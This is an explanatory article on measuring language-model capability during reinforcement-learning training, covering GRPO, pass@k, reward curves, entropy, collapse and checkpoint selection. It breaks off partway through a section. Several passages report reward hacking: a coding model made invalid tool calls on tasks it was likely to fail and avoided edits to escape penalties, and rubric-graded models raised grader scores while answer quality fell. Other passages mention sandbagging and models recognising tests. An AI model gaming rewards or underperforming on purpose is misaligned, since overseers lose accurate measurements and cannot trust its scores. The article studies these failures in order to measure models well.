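# Measuring a model's capabilities during production reinforcement learning

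## Reinforcement-learning training and the points at which capability is measured

A large language model goes through several kinds of training before its release. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

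For the strongest models, this last phase of training can run for weeks or months. Because the model changes throughout, developers save copies during the run and test them before it ends. The results are hard to interpret because a later copy can score higher than an earlier one without being more capable.

### One step of training

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) breaks the RL training loop into stages. The software draws a batch of tasks. Each task, with its tools and scoring rule, makes up an environment. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A grader, which may be a program that runs tests, another model or a person, gives each rollout a score, called the reward. The software then updates the weights to shift the model towards the better attempts, and the updated model produces the next batch of rollouts.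 The developer periodically evaluates a saved copy of the model and uses the result in decisions about the rest of the run.

The software still needs a rule for which attempts count as better. A widely used one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take eight attempts at one task, three of them correct, and give a correct attempt a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean of the group is 0.375 and its standard deviation about 0.484. GRPO scores each attempt against its own group:

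advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correct attempt comes out at about +1.29 and a wrong one at about −0.77. The same number applies to every token in the attempt, so a correct solution that includes two failed approaches gets credit for those too. The update makes the three correct attempts more likely and the five wrong ones less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by changing these probabilities. Recipes differ, and the research runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the mean but skip the division, which would give +0.625 and −0.375 in this example.

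Each attempt is compared only with the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, and that a group without spread contributes almost nothing. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a task it solves in all eight attempts or fails in all eight, whereas a single success among eight gets an advantage of about +2.65. As a result, training acts mainly on tasks the model solves only some of the time, and these tasks change as the model improves. Some recipes discard groups with identical rewards. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, and notes that the proportions of tasks the model actually trains on can then differ from the planned mix.

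### Research runs and production runs

Most of what researchers know about RL comes from runs small enough to control. The Indic-language study just mentioned is typical. One of its configurations trains on four environments, and the study saves a copy of the model every five updates and compares update 30 with update 40. At this scale, a research group can keep the task list fixed, change one setting at a time, and, if the budget allows, repeat the whole run with a different random seed.

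A production run, which is meant to yield a model for release or internal use, is messier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one in some detail. The main RL stage trains the model on 21 environments at once, drawn from 37 datasets that cover mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, puzzles and tool use. NVIDIA combined the environments because it found that training on one at a time caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. Each update uses 256 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 4,096 rollouts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total at 1.2 million rollouts. If that figure covers the whole stage, the model went through only about 290 updates of this size.

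Training conditions changed over those updates. Partway through, NVIDIA raised the maximum length of an attempt from 49,000 to 64,000 tokens. It also cut the share of prompts that ask for brief reasoning from 2% to 1%, and removed competitive coding from those prompts. Later stages applied RL to whole software-engineering tasks, which are too slow to mix with the rest, and used RL against a model trained on human preferences. For the successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA doubled the batch to 8,192 rollouts and followed the main stage with two rounds of distillation, in which the model learns to match more than ten specialised "teacher" models. Developers of closed models may well organise training differently, but their runs are unlikely to be simpler.

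Production runs also get interrupted. At around a thousand GPUs, NVIDIA hit hardware faults that forced full restarts of the job. A restart resumes from the last saved state, which in RL includes more than the weights. In the large-scale RL system described in *RLAX* (2025), the sampling of the task mix, the graders' outcomes and the record of which model version produced which rollout must also stay consistent across restarts. That system resumed after a real interruption with no visible kink in its reward curve. A system that restored this state less carefully could produce a kink unrelated to learning.

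To keep expensive hardware busy, the Nemotron run generates attempts while it trains. It sends new weights to the generating machines as soon as they are ready, so a single attempt can contain tokens from more than one version of the model. The reward logged at a given moment therefore may not reflect the performance of any single version. To learn what a particular version can do, the developer has to freeze it and test it separately.

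### What a measurement consists of

The frozen version is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, which some developers call a "snapshot". It is natural to compare two checkpoints when one was trained from the other, but training can also branch. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two RL runs that start from different checkpoints, never share weights, and each produce a deployable model. In the Nemotron 3 Ultra pipeline, some teacher models branch off from the main model, train separately, and feed back into it.

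A held-out test is a set of tasks kept out of training and used only for measurement. For one of the Ultra teachers, NVIDIA set aside 3,000 science problems, chosen because their pass rates were between 0.25 and 0.80. Problems that every attempt solves, or that no attempt solves, are useless for both training and detecting change.

During a test, the model works through a harness, the software that provides its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time and tokens. A grader scores the result, as in training, and sometimes it is the same grader. Training and deployment can also share a harness. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the RL runs use the same harness that customers use, so any change to the product also changes what the model trains against.

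The plainest score is pass@1, the ordinary success rate on a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on testing language models, gives the standard way to estimate it from n attempts of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. A test's score is the average pass@k over all its tasks. For the eight attempts above, with three correct, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.64 and pass@4 is 0.93, so the same model can look mediocre or nearly perfect on the same task depending on k. Sampling settings also affect the score. Lambert notes that more random sampling can lower pass@1 while it raises pass@100.

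### Capability and tendency

For most of these tests, capability means what a model can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying, as opposed to what it tends to do when simply given a task. RL changes both, and a single score does not separate them.

One of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teacher models learned to abstain when uncertain instead of inventing an answer. On a test that counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones, a model trained this way could lose points even though its knowledge hasn't changed, because it no longer makes guesses that are sometimes right. Conversely, a model's score rises when it learns to finish a task it used to abandon halfway. It has gained a habit rather than an ability if a better prompt would have got the earlier checkpoint to finish too.

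Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, sampling or further training to bring out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body, recommends checking whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusal, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Some developers keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions solely for testing, because ordinary safety training can mask abilities that a determined user could recover.

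RL is itself a powerful form of elicitation, and researchers disagree about how much of what it produces was already latent in the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate over this at length. A definition of capability can't settle the dispute, and "well prompted and trying" also has no natural upper limit, because someone can always try a better prompt. In practice, a capability claim describes what a model can do with a stated amount of elicitation effort, and the Forum suggests setting that amount by what a realistic adversary could manage.

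A model's tendencies are worth measuring separately from its capabilities. Zhang and colleagues use one set of checks to test whether capability gains are valid, attributable and reproducible, and another to look for unsafe behaviour and lost skills that a rising score can hide.

### What mid-run measurements are for

Developers most often use capability measurements to steer training. Lambert says that laboratories work to raise scores on about 50 prioritised evaluations, and that developers choose data mixes and training settings by benchmark results. The Nemotron 3 Ultra team, for instance, tested its chat teacher after each round of RL, looked for weaknesses and gathered new training data to address them. It also re-measured the difficulty of its terminal tasks whenever accuracy levelled off.

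Developers also have to choose which checkpoint to keep, and the last one is not always the best. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) calls RL fine-tuning notoriously unstable because performance fluctuates during training. It also warns that the reward from the training tasks takes little computation to use but can favour checkpoints that do poorly elsewhere. In the Indic-language study, the selection rule preferred update 30 unless update 40 had kept its performance on a mathematics benchmark, and the study reports update 40.

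The third use is to decide whether the model is capable enough to need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes light, automated tests during training as leading indicators. An unexpected jump in a risky area prompts fuller testing, and if that confirms the concern, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the run or restrict access inside the company. An unexpectedly low result can also warrant a closer look, because the test may be broken or the model may be holding back. The Forum says that methods for estimating a later checkpoint's capabilities from an earlier one's results are not yet reliable, so developers estimate conservatively.

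These uses can tolerate different errors. Suppose a harness lowers every checkpoint's score by about five points. This hardly affects a comparison of data mixes, because the loss cancels out. But it may make the measurement useless for deciding whether the model has crossed a safety threshold, because the test understates what the model can do, and missing an ability is usually a more serious mistake than overstating one.

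### What a change in score is made of

Say that a checkpoint from week six scores eight points higher than one from week three. The rise can combine five things:

observed change = change in ability + change in elicitation + change in the test + change in the model's response to being tested + chance

Ability is the part of a score that people usually want to measure. Elicitation covers everything that helps a given model show what it can do, such as a better prompt, more tools or a longer time limit. Lambert cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points with no change in the model.

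The test consists of the tasks, the grader and the rule that turns attempts into a score. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that further RL kept improving the model's coverage scores on tool-use tasks but not its official score, which applies a threshold. If someone switched from one score to the other between checkpoints, the scoring rule would cause an apparent change in progress.

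The model's response to being tested is a separate term because RL can change it. A later checkpoint may refuse more often, recognise that it is being tested, or have learned to look for a shortcut to the score.

Benchmark scores vary by chance more than many comparisons allow for. Lambert reports the results of running the same models repeatedly on the same benchmarks during the development of the open model Olmo 3. The standard deviation was 0.25 points on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference between two single GPQA runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point rise between checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint adds an upward bias. If ten equally capable checkpoints were each run once on GPQA, the highest score would on average exceed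 their true level by about 2.3 points, assuming independent and normally distributed noise.

The parts of the equation often interact, so their separate effects do not add up to the total change. For example, the week-three checkpoint might score 40% under a short token limit and 42% under a long one, while the week-six checkpoint scores 45% and 60%. A developer who tested the first under the short limit and the second under the long one would see a rise of 20 points. Training alone adds 5 points at the short limit, and the longer limit alone adds 2 on the older checkpoint. The other 13 appear only when both change, because the later model has learned to make better use of the extra tokens. Whether to call those 13 points ability or elicitation is partly a matter of convention. The developer can detect them only by running all four combinations, which means keeping the old checkpoint and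 harness and paying for the extra tests.

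## What the training run's own signals show

Running every old checkpoint under every harness takes a lot of compute, but a training run also produces several measurements that need almost no extra compute. The software already has to score each rollout, so it can log the mean reward at every update, along with the length of the responses and how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With some additional compute, the developer can also hold out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks and run the model on them at intervals.

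### Mean reward

Mean reward is the average score of the rollouts in a batch. If the tasks are fixed and the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, mean reward is the success rate on the training tasks, but in large runs the tasks often change.

Suppose a run has 100 tasks. At first the model always solves 50 of them and solves the other 50 in 20% of attempts, so the mean reward is 0.6. Some weeks later it solves the harder 50 in 40% of attempts. By then the software has dropped the easy tasks, since tasks the model always solves no longer teach it anything, and the log shows a mean reward of 0.4. If the model can still do the easy tasks, its success rate over all 100 has risen to 0.7, even though the recorded reward has fallen by a third. Nobody can check this from the log, because it no longer includes the easy tasks.

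Real training recipes shift toward harder problems as the model improves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed a problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 0.9, and found that this improved the final result. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model behind a popular AI code editor, describes a gentler version in which training draws more and more on harder tasks late in the run. Cursor identifies these tasks by how many turns and thinking tokens they take.

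The mix also shifts, without anyone deciding on it, in recipes that discard groups with identical rewards. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, express the effect as a proportion:

effective share of an environment ∝ planned share × fraction of its groups with mixed rewards

An environment's weight in training can therefore grow as the model starts to succeed there and shrink once it nearly always succeeds, even though the environment's planned share stays the same. Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the actual mix of environments in their own runs because their logs did not identify the discarded groups.

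The reward may also measure more than task success. Composer's reward includes a length penalty, terms for coding style and communication, and deductions for faults such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Cursor occasionally added new terms during training when it saw behaviour it disliked. Each addition changes the reward's scale, so a sudden change in the reward curve may only reflect an edit to the reward function. Logging each component separately removes that ambiguity, but correcting for the changing task mix requires a fixed set of tasks.

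### Held-out tasks and fitted curves

Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems in their mathematics dataset. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each of them 16 times. At their basic batch size of 768 attempts, this adds about a fifth to the number of attempts the run has to generate. Random variation in the attempts gives the average score a standard error of less than half a percentage point. The model never trains on these problems, so memorised answers don't inflate the score.

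They then fitted a curve to the held-out scores:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, R(C) is the expected pass rate, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The paper's best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. If a run with that ceiling started at 0.35 with B equal to 2, the pass rate would be 0.48 at C_mid, about 0.56 at twice that compute and just under 0.60 at four times.

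The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the second half. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between two recipes is weak evidence that one is better.

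The ceiling depends on the training recipe as much as on the model. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer responses also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so a production run that changes its task mix or token limits partway, as NVIDIA's did, may well move onto a different curve.

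It is also hard to tell from early data whether a ceiling exists. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling, on which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both curves to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model up to update 200, then continued training to update 350, nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off much as the sigmoid predicted. A good fit before any levelling off is therefore weak evidence of where a run will end up.

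Using the curve to predict scores on other tasks is even riskier. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to scores on held-out problems from the same dataset as the training problems. In their largest run, scores on a separate mathematics contest rose along with the held-out scores, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out scores kept improving. Cheng and colleagues found that their predictions held for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning, and that scores on single benchmarks deviated more from the predictions than the average over several did.

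Gains on the training tasks may not carry over to other tasks. A plausible reason is that RL makes the model favour the approaches that earn reward in training, and these help on another task only if they also work there. Which approaches the model comes to favour depends partly on what it preferred beforehand. The same mathematics training moved the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, so a curve fitted to the training domain may not even predict whether performance elsewhere will rise or fall.

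### Response length

In studies that Hu and colleagues review, responses first get shorter during RL, as the model picks up basic skills, and then longer, as it learns to plan and reflect. The later growth may not be a sign of deeper reasoning, because in work the same survey covers, response length often depended more on how closely a problem resembled the training data than on how much computation it needed. Models also wrote less again on the hardest problems, even when they had tokens left.

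The training recipe itself pushes length around. Cursor removed a length term from GRPO because it biases how long responses become, and added its own penalty:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curvature of the penalty. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of x add 2 points to the penalty and the next three add about 1.3. The penalty for extra effort is therefore highest on easy tasks, where the model needs few steps. Composer learned to save steps, for example by making several tool calls at once, so a fall in length can come entirely from greater efficiency. At one point it also began writing long chains of thought in code comments, which a simple count of thinking tokens would exclude.

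Length is more useful for detecting when attempts are being cut off. An attempt that hits the token limit may fail even though the model was on the right track, so if more attempts hit the limit as responses grow, reward can fall with no loss of ability. Khatri and colleagues handle overlong attempts by inserting a phrase that ends the thinking and asks for a final answer, so their logged lengths partly reflect where they set the limit.

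### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its choices. For one next token with possible values of probability p, it is

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90–10, and 0 when one token is certain. The log usually shows the average over all the tokens in a batch. Entropy tends to fall during RL because training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

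One study in the survey by Hu and colleagues attributes the performance gains of basic RL algorithms entirely to this fall in entropy, which would imply that the model stops improving once its entropy can fall no further. Another links the collapse of entropy to worse results on questions unlike the training ones. A third argues that entropy over tokens is a poor measure of the variety of ideas, since a model can phrase one method in many ways, and proposes looking at the model's internal activations instead.

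Low entropy by itself shows little about ability, because the model could be reliably right or reliably wrong. It is a better guide to how much the model can still learn from the run, since attempts that all come out alike leave no differences in reward to learn from.

### Rise and collapse

A reward curve sometimes falls because the model has got worse at the tasks it is training on. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell close to zero by update 200, although the task and goal stayed the same. Testing the model every 100 updates would have missed the peak.

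That was a single run, but Lin found the same pattern when chaining together ten short runs of 20 updates each, with several seeds and two model sizes. Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO raised the 7B model's average final score from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the short runs still ended about 17 points below their peaks. Stopping early and carrying the best checkpoint forward raised REINFORCE's score to 22.2%. Adding early stopping to GRPO helped in two of three seeds, but in the third the model still collapsed in the last short run.

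Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training with five RL recipes, including GRPO, on both Qwen and Phi models. They attribute the drops to training that concentrates on one way of solving each problem until the model can no longer use the others, even when prompted to. If prompting can't restore the other methods, the model has lost some ability in addition to changing which method it uses by default.

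They also propose a warning signal that the software can compute from the rollouts. For each of the G attempts at a task, let v be the direction in which the model's output scores would have to move to make that attempt more likely. Then

index = |v₁ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + … + |v_G|²)

The index is 1 when the attempts pull in unrelated directions and G when they all pull in exactly the same direction. Huang and colleagues used models that had not yet undergone RL to set an alarm threshold of 1.013. In the GRPO run they plot, the index crosses this threshold early in training, well before accuracy collapses, so the alarm gives the developer little idea of when the collapse will come. All the standard recipes they tested on a 2026 mathematics contest eventually collapsed, so those runs can't show how often the alarm would sound in a healthy run.

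Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that GRPO and two of its relatives tend towards a single dominant strategy. This seems to conflict with the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, which was stable for 7,400 updates. But both results could be right, because the argument holds only under certain conditions and with high probability, and the stable run used a different loss function. Khatri and colleagues also found that some of their other design choices became unstable in longer runs. Collapse seems to be avoidable, but a smooth curve so far doesn't guarantee that a run will stay stable.

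### Choosing a checkpoint from the logs

The best checkpoint may come from the middle of the run, and testing every checkpoint to find it takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* proposes a method that uses only the training logs. For each checkpoint, it takes the tasks from the preceding 100 updates and ranks them by how low a probability the model assigned to its own answers. It then averages the rewards the model earned on the few per cent of tasks where it was most uncertain. The reasoning is that checkpoints perform about the same on easy tasks and differ on hard ones.

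The method's results are mixed and come only from models of about a billion parameters or fewer. After Falcon3-1B was trained on school-level word problems, the checkpoints the method chose averaged 20.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 17.5% for the last checkpoint and 18.2% for those chosen on held-out tasks. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the method's checkpoints averaged 20.3%, slightly below the last checkpoint (21.0%) and those chosen on held-out tasks (21.5%). On a small contest benchmark, the spread between seeds was nearly as large as the average score.

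Some of this noise probably comes from the small number of tasks. At eight tasks per update, 100 updates cover 800 tasks, so the hardest 3% is only 24 tasks, and each checkpoint gets a different 24. The attempts also come from every version of the model during those updates, not from the checkpoint itself. Such a score could help shortlist checkpoints for proper testing, but it is weak evidence for choosing the final one.

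### Abilities outside the reward

A reward curve tracks only the abilities that the reward measures. Raj and colleagues used GRPO to train a model for English and eight Indian languages on mathematics, structured output, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions. Its score on MATH rose by 36 points. On XQuAD, which tests finding answers in a supplied passage, its score rose by 12 points in English and fell by 19 in the Indian languages, under the same scoring rule.

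The reward included nothing for answering in an Indian language. Among attempts at the same task that differed in script, answers in Latin script earned 0.17 more reward on average. This is only a correlation, since those answers may also have differed in correctness or length, but it is consistent with a drift that the reward did not discourage. The tests before and after training took place weeks apart, and the exact harness versions are lost, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction.

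A second version of the model, with added training in Indian-language instructions, did far better on the tasks where scores had fallen and kept the MATH gain. But it scored 13 points lower than the first version on a coding benchmark and 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These differences do not show up in either version's mathematics score.

The MATH gain itself needs a second look. The model is supposed to put its final answer in a box, and the score splits accordingly:

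score = share boxed × accuracy when boxed + share unboxed × accuracy when unboxed

Overall accuracy before RL was 0.552 × 91.1% + 0.448 × 1.5%, or about 51%. Afterwards it was 0.916 × 92.6% + 0.084 × 11.4%, or about 86%. Because these totals pool all 5,000 problems, the gain is slightly smaller than 36 points. Nearly all of the rise is associated with more frequent boxing, and accuracy among boxed answers hardly changed. The earlier checkpoint may have solved many problems without boxing the answer, or failed to reach an answer at all. Regrading the unboxed responses would have shown which, but Raj and colleagues did not do this.

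### When the grader's score rises and quality falls

No program can check the answers to open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, so developers often have another model grade each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with a cheap model as the grader. Every 20 updates, both the training grader and a stronger model from a different developer graded the Qwen model's responses to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much to use, which was too expensive for grading every rollout.

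The two scores rose together at first. Around update 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 updates. Over the last 200 of those updates, the reward on the science training tasks averaged 95%, so the training log would have looked excellent.

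Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either grader can't explain this, because it would shift a curve up or down without making one fall as the other rises. The stronger grader's errors might change as the model's style changes, so they also looked at the responses, which had become uniform and template-like late in training. Low entropy went with worse answers here. As a remedy, they leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each update, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. This raised the average late score on science questions from 50% to 57%, but quality still fell well below its peak.

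A better grader using the same kind of rubric can still miss some reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses three strong models as outside judges and separates cases where the training grader wrongly credits a criterion from cases where the rubric is at fault. When the rubric is at fault, even strong graders who follow it prefer responses that judges without a rubric consider worse overall. Detecting this requires a person or model to compare whole responses without a rubric.

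### Training on live traffic

Cursor trains Composer on its customers' real use of the product. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. Before deploying the new checkpoint, Cursor checks it for significant regressions on its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The whole cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its code-suggestion model, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next update.

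The speed matters because the data should come from the same version of the model that is being trained. The speed also means that the tasks are whatever customers bring that day, so reward can change when the traffic does. Comparing two versions on live users at the same time avoids this problem. In such a test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1% and responses came 10.3% faster. These results show how the product's performance changed for its users, and they could come from better judgement about when to act as easily as from greater skill.

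Two faults in the reward show how poorly such numbers can reflect ability. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding those failures would raise the average of the remaining examples, the opposite of what happened in the 100-task example. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

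When checkpoints come this fast, testing each one only against the one before can miss a slow decline. A loss of 0.2 points is too small to notice in most benchmarks, but if it happened at every checkpoint, with a new one every five hours, it would add up to almost 7 points in a week. To catch this, a developer also has to compare the newest checkpoint with one from weeks earlier, on the same version of the test. Cursor regularly updates CursorBench with harder tasks, so it would need to keep the old versions and continue running them.

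## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Comparing a new checkpoint with one from weeks earlier shows whether the score has changed, but not whether the earlier checkpoint could have matched the new score with a better prompt, more attempts or a more forgiving grader. Researchers disagree about how often it could. Some think RL mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, while others think RL can also teach a model tasks it couldn't do at all before.

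Whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones affects how a developer should interpret a gain in the middle of a run. If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, the model before RL and the week-three checkpoint already had most of the abilities that the week-six checkpoint shows. A developer worried about a dangerous ability should then test for it before the run starts, with many attempts and strong elicitation, and should treat a low single-attempt score in week three as weak evidence that the ability is absent. If RL adds abilities, elicitation at the start could not have uncovered them, and the developer has to keep testing for as long as training continues.

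### Success rate and coverage

Most of the experiments use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. At large k, it measures coverage, the share of tasks the model can solve within many attempts. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RL, solves each of ten tasks in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, while pass@100 falls from about 99% to 60%. The trained model scores higher than the base model only when each task gets 17 or fewer attempts.

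Which of these numbers matters depends on whether the user can check the model's answers. A base model that is right 5% of the time is of little use to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, but a user who can check every attempt automatically, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, can get a solution from it in 20 attempts on average.

Coverage is also hard to measure. When researchers make only k attempts at each task, pass@k records only whether any attempt succeeded, so a task solved once by luck counts as much as one solved soundly a hundred times. A run of failures also can't prove that an ability is absent. After 1,024 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be nearly 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Language models give every possible answer a nonzero probability, so a finding that a model "never" solves a task means only that it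 failed within the number of attempts made.

### Base and trained models at large k

The best-known evidence that RL narrows coverage comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

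They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and measured it at three points in the run. The table gives percentages for the training problems and for 821 held-out problems from the same source.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out | Pass@256, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Update 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
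| Update 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Update 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 updates raised the held-out success rate by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 raised held-out success by only 3 more points and lowered coverage by more than 4, while success on the training problems rose by another 16. At 128 problems per update, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so by the end the model was probably fitting those particular problems. The results therefore can't separate the effects of RL itself from the effects of repeating a small set of tasks.

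A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. Of 25 such problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 and the trained model for 23. On a 2024 mathematics contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved.

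They go further and claim that the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model. The evidence for this is weaker. They show that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested only two contest problems.

These runs may have been too short, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually surpass the base model. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with ProRL, a recipe for much longer runs. It adds several safeguards against collapse, including a penalty for drifting from a periodically replaced reference copy of the model. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model solved puzzles on which its starting model did poorly.

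Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. For the second version, the starting model and the trained model both solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

Some of those gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in n attempts on average, a test with n attempts records at least one success only about 63% of the time, so two such tests of the same model would disagree on that question almost half the time. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, but here losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

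The tasks that make up the average gave very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate from 12% to 96%, but the models before and after training both solved every question within 2,048 attempts, so training had made the model far more reliable without extending its coverage. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024. On three other puzzle types, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show. The claim by Liu and colleagues therefore holds up for some puzzles but not for the whole test set. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports another case that supports the claim, in which RL in stages brought a model to a 100% success rate on one family of synthetic puzzles. RL's contribution is easier to trace with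 a single family of tasks than with a large mixed training set.

Coverage can also rise and then fall within a run. Wu and colleagues tracked it throughout training, using 256 attempts per question. On two mathematics benchmarks, the model's coverage rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended below its starting level. A developer who measured coverage only once, in the middle of that run, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the final model's coverage.

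The narrowing may occur because RL can reinforce only the successes that appear in its own rollouts. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts contains a success. The model learns nothing about that task from the other groups, and updates on other tasks may make the rare solution even less likely. Sampling more attempts per task or training for longer gives RL more chances to reinforce the rare solution before it disappears. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32, coverage at high k improved slightly, but the base model's coverage was still higher.

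### The checkpoint that RL starts from

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning, the training stage that usually comes before RL. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran RL alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

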